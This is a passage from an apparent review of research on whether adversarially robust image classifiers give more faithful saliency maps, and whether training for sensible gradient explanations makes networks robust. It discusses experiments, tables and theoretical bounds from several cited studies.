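A small calculation shows how robustness can produce this difference. Suppose the first five numbers are $(1,0,0,0,0)$ and a classifier adds them up. The score is 1, and all five gradients are equal. An attacker who lowers each number by 0.35 reduces the score by 1.75, to −0.75, and four fifths of that drop comes from the four zeros, which contributed nothing to the original score. Now suppose the classifier first sets any number within 0.35 of zero to zero and moves the rest 0.35 closer to zero. The clean score is 0.65. The same attack lowers it only to 0.30, so the prediction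 doesn't change. Small changes to the four zeros no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and only the informative number appears in the saliency map.

The second classifier's saliency map still describes only its local behavior. With a budget of 0.42, the informative number would count for 0.23 and the other four for −0.07 each, which is enough to flip the prediction. The saliency map would not show this, because the gradients of those four numbers are zero until they have moved by 0.35.

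### The same predictions with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of a class's score can be almost anything. A classifier turns its scores $f_i(x)$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The added amount can also be a function of the image, $g(x)$, which changes the gradient of every score by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves all the predictions the same. For example, $g$ could be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that form a picture of a cat. If the weights were large enough, the saliency map for every image would show that cat.

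The trick also works on robust networks. Robustness depends only on the predicted labels, so the altered network withstands the same attacks as the original. A robust network can therefore have a meaningless saliency map, and the clear maps of real robust networks must come from how people train them.

This trick doesn't change the gradient of the loss, or of one score's lead over another, because the added amount cancels. Since Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with loss gradients, the trick can't explain their results. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients can also mislead. Adding a ripple such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient for the first pixel by as much as 10.

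To explain why gradients usually show something sensible when they could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a class's score also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class. The gradient would then point towards more typical images and reflect the data as much as the decision. They tested this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One training method, score matching, pushed the scores towards measuring typicality, another pushed them away from it, and a third penalised large gradients. They then generated images from each network by following its gradient, and tested whether a separate network could recognise the class.

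| Network | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Score matching reversed | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks whose generated images were easier to recognise also had clearer saliency maps. The gradient penalty did best, although it was not designed to model the images.

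Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The maps from score matching and the gradient penalty were best at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy. They did better than the standard network's own map even when tested on that network. This is a problem for using such tests to measure faithfulness. A map from a different network can't show the standard network's quirks, so these maps probably did better by locating the object, which both networks rely on.

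### Clear maps without adversarial training

Other ways of making a network robust also give clear gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many copies of the image with random noise added. Smoothing guarantees, with high probability, that no $\ell_2$ attack below a certain size can change the prediction. They smoothed a ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but never on attacks. When they changed images step by step to raise the score of another class, the images came to look like that class, as they do with adversarially trained networks. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered fragments of the object over the image. They showed this with pictures and did not measure the resemblance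 numerically. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) supports the finding with a theorem that training on noisy images implicitly trains the network to align its gradients.

Smoothing also shows how a clear saliency map can describe the wrong network. A smoothed network averages the original network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, so its gradient is the average of the original network's gradients over those copies. SmoothGrad, a popular explanation method, computes this average for ordinary networks. Its map looks cleaner than the plain gradient, but it is the gradient of the smoothed network, while the user relies on the unsmoothed network's predictions.

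### Robustness on and off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that covers all these training methods. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images are thought to lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all combinations. A small change along this surface gives another plausible image, such as one with the cat's ear slightly turned, while a change that leaves the surface adds something like static.

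Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output much less than changes in general. For very small random noise $u$, with $u_{\text{off}}$ the part that leaves the surface, they prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}$$

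where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. This follows because a small change alters the output by the gradient times the change. If the gradient has length 4 along the surface and length 3 away from it, the ratio is $9/25$, or 36%. When the ratio is close to zero, the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface and therefore looks like a change to a natural image.

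Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of every label for every image, follows only the signal. They hypothesise that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it follows only the signal.

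Robust training doesn't distinguish between changes along the surface and changes away from it, so we need to explain why it would favour one. Srinivas and colleagues give an informal explanation, using a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. That penalty splits into a part along the surface and a part away from it. The network needs some gradient along the surface to tell one natural image from another, but it can shrink the other part without losing accuracy.

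They measured both kinds of robustness in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, estimating the surface with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). To measure how meaningful a gradient looks, they compared it with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more natural. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

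| Regime | Response to changes off the surface | Response to changes along the surface | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker than along the surface | Roughly constant | High | Most meaningful |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Falling | Falls steeply | Less meaningful again |

Gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training all showed the same pattern, and gradients also became less meaningful at high robustness on small ImageNet images. More robustness therefore improves the map only up to a point, after which the network stops responding even to changes that turn one natural image into another. We would expect this from Chalasani and colleagues' rule, since a large enough budget shrinks every weight.

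Another experiment, by Srinivas and colleagues, comes closer to testing faithfulness. They added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for a robust network.

The theory has some gaps. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their measure also gives higher scores to gradients that resemble natural images in general, including backgrounds, although their theory implies that only the signal should appear in them. And if the data contain useful non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, those features are part of the signal. An ideal classifier would use them, and its gradient would include patterns that people can't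 recognise.

Even an ideal classifier can leak when the signal moves around. Take the five numbers from Shah and colleagues' simplified task and add a little random noise to each. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the odds that $y=+1$ is

$$\log\sum_j e^{x_j/\sigma^2} - \log\sum_j e^{-x_j/\sigma^2}$$

At $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the gradient is proportional to about $(1,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Each zero has a quarter of the informative number's influence because, if the label were −1, the signal would most likely be in one of the zeros. The ideal map is much better than the standard network's, but it still gives the zeros some saliency.

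### Nine explanation methods on twelve networks

Most of this evidence concerns plain gradients, but people often use other methods. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on twelve ImageNet networks. Five of the networks were standard, five were robust networks of the same designs, and two were trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Three of the methods use gradients with respect to the pixels: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. Two build class activation maps from the last convolutional layer. The other four cover, blur or mask parts of the image and measure the effect on the output.

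They scored the maps on 2,000 correctly classified images in four ways. Two scores measure whether a map finds the object. One checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and the other checks whether the whole bright region matches that box. The deletion score measures how fast the network's confidence falls as the highest-ranked pixels are blacked out step by step. The insertion score measures how fast confidence rises as pixels are added to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked.

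| Score | Pixel-gradient methods | Class activation maps | Covering and masking methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel in the box | Robust networks better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Match with the box | Robust networks better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Deletion | Robust networks better | Robust networks better | Robust networks better |
| Insertion | Standard networks better | Standard networks better | Standard networks better |

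Robust training made saliency maps better at locating objects only for the methods that depend on pixel gradients. Class activation maps are coarse and may already average away the noise that robust training removes. They also matched the bounding box around the object best overall.

The deletion and insertion scores contradict each other, and Nourelahi and colleagues trace this to confidence. The standard ResNet-50 gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one only 0.56. A network that starts with less confidence has a lower curve throughout, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score, whatever the map shows. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a correlation of 0.88. Comparing standard and robust networks by these scores therefore gives little evidence about faithfulness, which the scores are supposed to measure.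 Nourelahi and colleagues left out the retraining test because it would have taken too much computation. The object-finding scores avoid the confidence problem, but they are valid only if the network uses the object. A faithful map of a network that relies on the background would score badly.

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, found a wider benefit. They outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs by hand and divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside. Adversarial training raised this ratio for five of six attribution methods, including one based on class activation maps. In the integrated-gradients maps, it did so mainly by lowering the attribution of the background. Adversarial training also made the maps of differently trained networks more alike.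 Santos and colleagues note that Moayeri and colleagues had reported the opposite, that adversarially trained networks are relatively more sensitive to the background, but question whether that result was statistically significant. If Moayeri and colleagues' result holds, a map that mainly highlights the object could omit some of what a robust network responds to.

### Attributions that follow bright pixels and edges

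Robust networks' gradients tend to follow edges, which people read as a sign that the networks use the object's shape. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Feature salience*, where "salience" means how much something stands out visually. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

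The networks from the first condition used the watermark. They scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat with probability 0.92 on similar test images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. A faithful explanation should therefore give the watermark more weight in these networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average attribution, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in attribution. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a network, highlighted the watermark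 in much the same way.

Part of the effect comes from the attribution formulas. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, for instance, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that darker pixels had higher values, networks classified the animals equally well, but three of the methods tended to give the watermarked area less attribution than before, or at least no more.

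These results don't prove that the attributions are unfaithful in every sense. A network trained without watermarks may still respond strongly to one, and a network trained with a watermark on half of all images may need to detect it in order to subtract it. Clark and colleagues also tested only standard networks and didn't test plain gradients. Adversarial training might reduce a network's response to an uninformative watermark, as it did with the null block in BlockMNIST. But integrated gradients would still multiply by brightness, so it could still favour bright pixels in a robust network. Training robust networks under the same three conditions would show how much of the problem remains.

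### Text and tables

For text and tables, there is no obvious equivalent of a saliency map looking right. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that adversarial training on such data can even make explanations less faithful, but its support for this is thin. It cites attacks on reading-comprehension and speech-recognition systems, which show that those systems are fragile but not what a robust version would learn. Its source on lower faithfulness is about convolutional networks in engineering.

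Recent work has mostly not measured whether a robust network's saliency map shows what the network uses. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to tables of financial data, but it judges explanations by how little they change under attack. A map that always highlighted the same column would score perfectly, whether or not the network used that column. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, add that such measures often pick up the weaknesses of the network instead of those of the explanation method. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures faithfulness, but only for explanations that language models write themselves, and it trains the models on better explanations, not against attacks. According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024),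 attribution methods can give very different results for the same text, and few researchers have tested which are faithful. It describes one way to test them, using artificial languages whose rules are known, much as Shah and colleagues knew where the digit was.

In the image experiments, leakage occurred when the informative block moved from image to image and disappeared when the block stayed in place. Leakage should therefore be less of a problem in tables, where a column always has the same meaning, unless different columns decide different cases. In a text, the decisive word can appear almost anywhere, as the digit can in BlockMNIST, so a standard network's gradient would probably highlight irrelevant words in places where decisive ones often occur.

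It is less clear that adversarial training would help with text. In the calculation with five numbers, it worked by making the classifier ignore small changes. A word can't change by 0.35, so an attacker has to replace it or alter the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. A network that ignores small changes to those numbers may still respond to a replaced word. It is also unclear which changes to text stay on the data manifold. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) estimates this for tabular data and predicts that explanations will be more stable under realistic changes than under random ones, but a stable explanation may still not show what the network uses.

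Shah and colleagues' tests don't require images, so researchers could also run them on tables and text. For tables, they could keep only the top-ranked or bottom-ranked columns in each row and retrain the network. For text, they could pair one informative sentence with one filler sentence in random order, then check whether the gradients of standard and robust networks highlight the filler.

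## Whether making explanations sensible makes a network robust

Adversarial training tends to give a network saliency maps that make sense to people. If salient and robust features are the same, a network trained to rely on sensible features should also resist attacks, even without adversarial training. Several groups have tested this by adding a term to the training loss that changes the network's input gradients or its learned features.

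### Penalising large gradients

The simplest such term makes the loss gradient short. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

The penalty treats all pixels alike, so it doesn't specify which ones should matter. Experiments on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) compared it with adversarial training, which used gradient-sign attacks with a budget of 0.3. The results are given as curves rather than tables. Against attacks made for other networks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to that budget, and the gradient penalty was usually better beyond it. Attacks made for the penalised networks themselves did more damage and also fooled the other networks.

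Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed altered images to 11 people. When Papernot's saliency attack targeted a penalised MNIST network, people saw the attacker's chosen digit in 16.4% of the images, compared with 2.0% for a standard network. They judged 41.8% of the penalised network's mistakes reasonable, compared with 26.0% of the standard network's, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

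The same study shows how a weak attack can make a network look robust. Defensive distillation divides a network's scores by a constant, here 50, during training but not afterwards, so the final scores are very large. With two labels, the slope of the loss is $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the correct label's lead. Multiplying the scores by 50 turns a lead of 2 into 100, which shrinks the slope from 0.12 to about $4\times10^{-44}$. A computer may round that to zero, and the gradient-sign attack then leaves the image unchanged. But this scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, and the distilled networks failed when Ross and Doshi-Velez used attacks made for another network.

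In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a gradient penalty with AutoAttack, which includes some attacks that don't use gradients. The penalty, $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, is the first-order estimate of how much an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise the loss, so it approximates adversarial training without computing any attacks. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, a Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer) trained with the penalty kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% after adversarial training, and took about 63% as long to train.

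Earlier researchers had found such penalties much less effective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, whose gradient changes in jumps, which makes it hard to penalise. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 using ReLU reached 6.82% accuracy under attack, while the same network using GELU, a smooth alternative, reached 30.00%. Adversarial training gave 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU.

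The penalty also changed where the gradients were large. In the standard transformer, the saliency map was weakest near edges in the image, and the correlation between saliency and edges was −0.45 on a logarithmic scale. In both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks, the correlation was +0.56, although the penalty did not explicitly encourage the network to use edges.

### Training gradients to match a target

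A more direct test is to choose a sensible explanation and train the network's gradient to match it. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, did this in three steps:

1. Train one network adversarially.
2. Compute its SmoothGrad map for every training image, and set the values close to the map's average to zero. Call the result $I(x)$.
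3. Train a new network on the clean images with the loss

$$L(x)-\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|\nabla f_y(x)\|_2$$

Here $f_y$ is the correct label's score. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target map, and the third makes the gradient short. Noack and colleagues tested the networks with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, the table compares their method with $\ell_2$ adversarial training and with a penalty on the gradients of all the scores.

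| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Gradient penalty only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Matching a robust network's maps | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Matching the same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Matching a standard network's maps | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |

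Training a network to match a robust network's saliency maps helped considerably, but those maps came from adversarial training, so the new network may have copied some of the old one's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than the plain gradients of the same robust network. On MNIST, the new network even outperformed the one that supplied its maps, with 41.22% accuracy against 32.07% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.25. However, the older network had been trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks.

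Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided using a robust network. Their loss sets a target $g_t(x)$ for the gradient of every class $t$, not only the correct one:

$$L(x)+\lambda\sum_t\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

One simple target is $r_t-x$, the direction from the image towards the average training image of class $t$. A more elaborate one comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

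$$\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is the change that would make the image more typical of class $t$, and the second is the change that would make it more typical of images in general. Diffusion models can estimate both for noisy images. Subtracting the second from the first gives the change that makes class $t$ more likely.

Ganz and colleagues tested all their networks with AutoAttack, and the table shows accuracy under attack. STL is a dataset with only 5,000 training images, and the ViT is a vision transformer trained from scratch.

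| Data and network | Attack | Class-average targets | Diffusion targets | Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 47.25% | 55.39% | 60.82% | 56.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 11.24% | 23.97% | 19.63% | 37.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 13.73% | 61.02% | 42.99% | 42.80% |
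| CIFAR-10, ViT | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.17% | 22.1% | 8.13% | 24.62% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 58.90% | 65.96% | 46.04% | 46.33% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 33.71% | 43.53% | 23.33% | 28.30% |

These results are the best evidence that sensible gradients can themselves protect a network. Standard training gave less than 1% accuracy in every row, and class averages require no knowledge of attacks. The improvements over adversarial training are less impressive because they come mainly from settings where adversarial training does badly. It needs a lot of data, which STL lacks, and it works poorly for transformers trained from scratch. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training was better when the test attack had the same norm and budget as the training attack. But when the $\ell_2$ budget doubled to 1, accuracy was 30.43% with diffusion targets and 18.81%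 after $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

When Ganz and colleagues combined their alignment loss with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack also rose, from 43.54% to 45.78%.

Simpler target maps improve robustness less. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* reports gains of 2–4% from using boxes or outlines around the object as targets. These are about as sensible as a target can be, but they don't show which changes inside the object would alter its class.

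### Length or direction

A network can become more robust because its gradients get smaller or because they point in better directions. Only the second would support the idea that sensible explanations make a network robust, but the two effects are hard to separate.

If training requires the earlier linear classifier without a constant to give the image $x=(3,4)$ a score of 5, the weights $(5/3,\,0)$ achieve this with a gradient of length 1.67, and the boundary is 3 away from the image. The weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ also achieve it, with a gradient of length 1, and the boundary is 5 away. For a fixed score, the more closely the gradient points towards the image, the shorter it is, so penalising its length leads to the same classifier as rewarding its direction. This may partly explain why the transformer's gradients moved to the edges when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only their length.

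In deep networks, the length and direction of gradients can vary separately, and Noack and colleagues ran the most careful control. They shuffled the pixels of the target maps, which keeps all the values but destroys the picture. On MNIST, the more pixels they shuffled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients got shorter. Their network trained with a gradient penalty alone also had shorter gradients but was less robust than the one trained on the robust maps. On CIFAR-10, the shuffled and unshuffled maps gave almost the same clean accuracy, but accuracy under the 4/255 attack was 29.19% with the shuffled maps and 46.64% with the unshuffled ones. Direction evidently matters, but it is less clear whether the target has to make sense to people, since shuffling also removes smoothness, and smoothness alone might help.

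Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a larger role for gradient length. They trained a transformer with no length penalty, rewarding it only for class gradients that pointed along the edges in the image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%, well above zero but well below the 51.58% achieved with the length penalty. Its saliency maps followed edges more closely than those of the adversarially trained network, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56, yet its accuracy under attack was 21 points lower. A network can therefore have more sensible maps by this measure and still be easier to attack. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of direction, because training may still have shortened the gradients even though the cosine used in the reward ignores length.

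A network might also satisfy an explanation loss without changing how it classifies. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) notes that earlier researchers trained networks to produce persuasive but misleading class activation maps for the correct label, with no loss of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret's trick of adding the same function of the image to every class's score similarly changes the gradients without changing the classification. A loss like Noack's doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the correct label's gradient, though the gains in robustness show that training didn't rely entirely on the trick. Ganz and colleagues make the trick harder to use by setting a different target for each class's gradient, since the gradient of one shared function can't point towards every class at once.

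### Separating the features inside the network

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) acts on learned features instead of gradients. Its first test uses images of two MNIST digits side by side, where only the left digit determines the label. A standard network was 96.86% accurate, but an attack on the right digit alone reduced its accuracy to 31.76%. In BlockMNIST, standard networks' gradients stopped highlighting the irrelevant block once the relevant digit stayed in one place. The relevant digit stays in one place here too, so a fixed position evidently doesn't protect a network against large attacks.

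H-SPLID divides the network's last layer of learned features, $z$, into two parts. A mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, gives a salient part $z_s=m\odot z$ and a non-salient part $z_n=(1-m)\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only the salient part is used to predict the label. Training minimises

$$\lambda_{c}L+\lambda_s\sum_i\|m\odot(z_i-\mu_{y_i})\|^2+\lambda_n\sum_i\|(1-m)\odot(z_i-\mu)\|^2+\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z_s)+\rho_n\,\mathrm{HSIC}(y,z_n)$$

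The second term pulls each image's salient features towards the average for its class, $\mu_{y_i}$, and the third pulls the non-salient features towards the overall average, $\mu$. HSIC measures statistical dependence and is zero for independent quantities, so the fourth term removes details of the image from the salient part, and the fifth removes information about the label from the non-salient part. After each pass through the data, the method updates the mask to favour features that vary little within a class compared with how much they vary across the whole dataset. It uses no annotations of which part of the image is relevant. In the two-digit test, accuracy under attack rose to 87.46%.

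Miklautz and colleagues also state a bound on how far an attack of $\ell_2$ size up to $r$ can move the network's scores $h$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\;\le\;C\,r\sqrt{ks}\;\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z_s)+o(r)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $s$ is the number of salient features, $C$ combines constants such as the size of the weights, and $o(r)$ is negligible for small attacks. The paper's best network for photographs of animals had only 14 salient features out of 512, which makes $\sqrt{s}$ about six times smaller than if all 512 were salient.

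The proof bounds the size of the average gradient but treats the result as a bound on the average size of the gradient. If a gradient is +10 on half of all inputs and −10 on the other half, its average is 0, but its average size is 10, and an attacker can exploit the gradient on every input. The proof therefore doesn't establish a bound on the average size, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

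The main experiment used photographs of four kinds of animal from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. When AutoAttack, with a budget of 2/255, could change only the background, the standard network was 41.6% accurate and the H-SPLID network 59.6%. When it could change the whole image, they were 20.9% and 48.8% accurate, and the best of six other regularisation methods reached 29.5%. H-SPLID's gain was larger when the attack could also change the animal, which suggests that the method reduces sensitivity in general, not just to backgrounds. Networks trained with H-SPLID did also seem to depend less on backgrounds. When Miklautz and colleagues placed objects from ImageNet in front of random backgrounds, the H-SPLID network was 59.5% accurate and a standard network 51.2%.

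The gains depend on the settings. In one series of COCO runs, raising $\lambda_n$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy under a 3/255 attack from 40.5% to 57.1%, but raising it to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy to 61.3%. Miklautz and colleagues chose the settings based on accuracy under projected gradient descent, so attacks influenced the result even though they were not part of training.

### Suppressing the features that LIME flags

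A defence from January 2026 uses explanations to find features that the network should not rely on. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME, a method that hides parts of an image in many combinations and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The weight $\beta_j$ in that model is the attribution of feature $j$. They flag a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

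- Its attribution is large, but a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, doesn't treat it as important.
- Its gradient is large, again without support from the reference network.
- Its attribution varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

They then set the flagged features to zero in the training images, penalise the network's gradient at those features, and retrain, repeating the cycle until the results settle. The loss is

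$$L(x)+\alpha\,L(x^{\text{adv}})+\frac{\lambda}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2$$

where $F$ is the set of flagged features and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is a gradient-sign attack on $x$. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 23.06% to 41.96%.

The middle term of the loss is ordinary adversarial training, which could account for the whole gain, but Wang and colleagues give no results for that term alone. Some of their other figures are also hard to explain. An attack should be harder to resist when noise is added to the images, yet the refined network was 90.32% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and only 71.41% accurate under the same attack on images without noise.

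Their theoretical bound also has a problem. It estimates the size of the smallest successful attack by dividing the predicted label's lead by the size of the gradient, but leaves out the flagged features because their gradients are now small. In the earlier classifier with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, leaving out the weak ones would give a smallest $\ell_\infty$ attack of $3/1=3$. The true size is $3/11$, or about 0.27, because the weak features' small gradients add up.

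### How the defences compare with adversarial training

Several of these results come from weak attacks, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Miklautz and colleagues' projected gradient descent took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting point, even when the budget was 1. When they attacked a block of background in the COCO photographs, doubling the budget from about half the brightness range to all of it raised the standard network's accuracy from 51.3% to 55.1%. A larger budget can't make an attack harder, so the attack must have missed changes that would have caused errors. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 19.9%. The two-digit test also relied on projected gradient descent, so its 87.46% may be too high.

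*Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that saliency-guided training, which masks some of the input features, made networks more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But all three attacks used in the paper rely on gradients, and a training method that changes gradients can make such attacks fail without moving the network's decision boundary.

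| Study | Strongest kind of test | Separates direction from length? | Role of attacks in building the defence | Result beside adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | Gradient-based attacks | No, penalises length only | Choosing the penalty's strength | Similar against attacks made for other networks |
| Noack and colleagues | Projected gradient descent | Largely, by shuffling the targets | Producing the target maps | Lower, except under the largest attacks on MNIST |
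| Ganz and colleagues | AutoAttack | Partly, rewards direction only | None in training | Higher on STL, mixed on CIFAR-10 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | AutoAttack | Partly, tests each in turn | None in training | 92% of its robust accuracy for length, 62% for direction |
| Miklautz and colleagues | AutoAttack | No | Choosing the settings | No comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Projected gradient descent | No | Part of the training loss | No comparison |

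No study in the table combines a strong attack, a target free of adversarial training and a control for gradient length. A new study could combine all three by repeating Ganz and colleagues' experiment with shuffled targets. For each network, researchers would make a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary by dividing the predicted label's lead by the length of that lead's gradient. They would then use AutoAttack to compare networks with the same estimate and the same clean accuracy. If the network with sensible targets still resisted larger attacks, shorter gradients could not be the reason.

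## Whether a stable prediction comes with a stable explanation

Robustness tests check whether a network keeps its label under attack, not whether its saliency map stays the same. If a tiny change to a photograph leaves the label alone but moves the bright part of the map from the object to the sky, the map can't simply have been showing what protects the prediction. Some predictions have several sufficient sets, so a possible exception is that the map moved from one to another and was right each time, but confirming this would take a verifier.

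### Moving the map without changing the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such changes by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\;\text{ and the label stays the same}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the saliency map, scaled so that its scores add up to 1, and $D$ measures how different two maps are. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the most salient pixels, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each takes up to 300 gradient-sign steps and, among the images that still get the original label, keeps the one whose map changed most. In a ReLU network the map doesn't respond to very small changes, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed the attacks on a smoothed copy of the network and applied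 them to the original.

Researchers attacked the saliency maps of SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, using 512 photographs that it had classified correctly. In one photograph of a trailer truck, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels moved the map's highlighted region to a cloud above the truck, while the predicted label stayed "trailer truck". Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third attribution method were all vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the least so.

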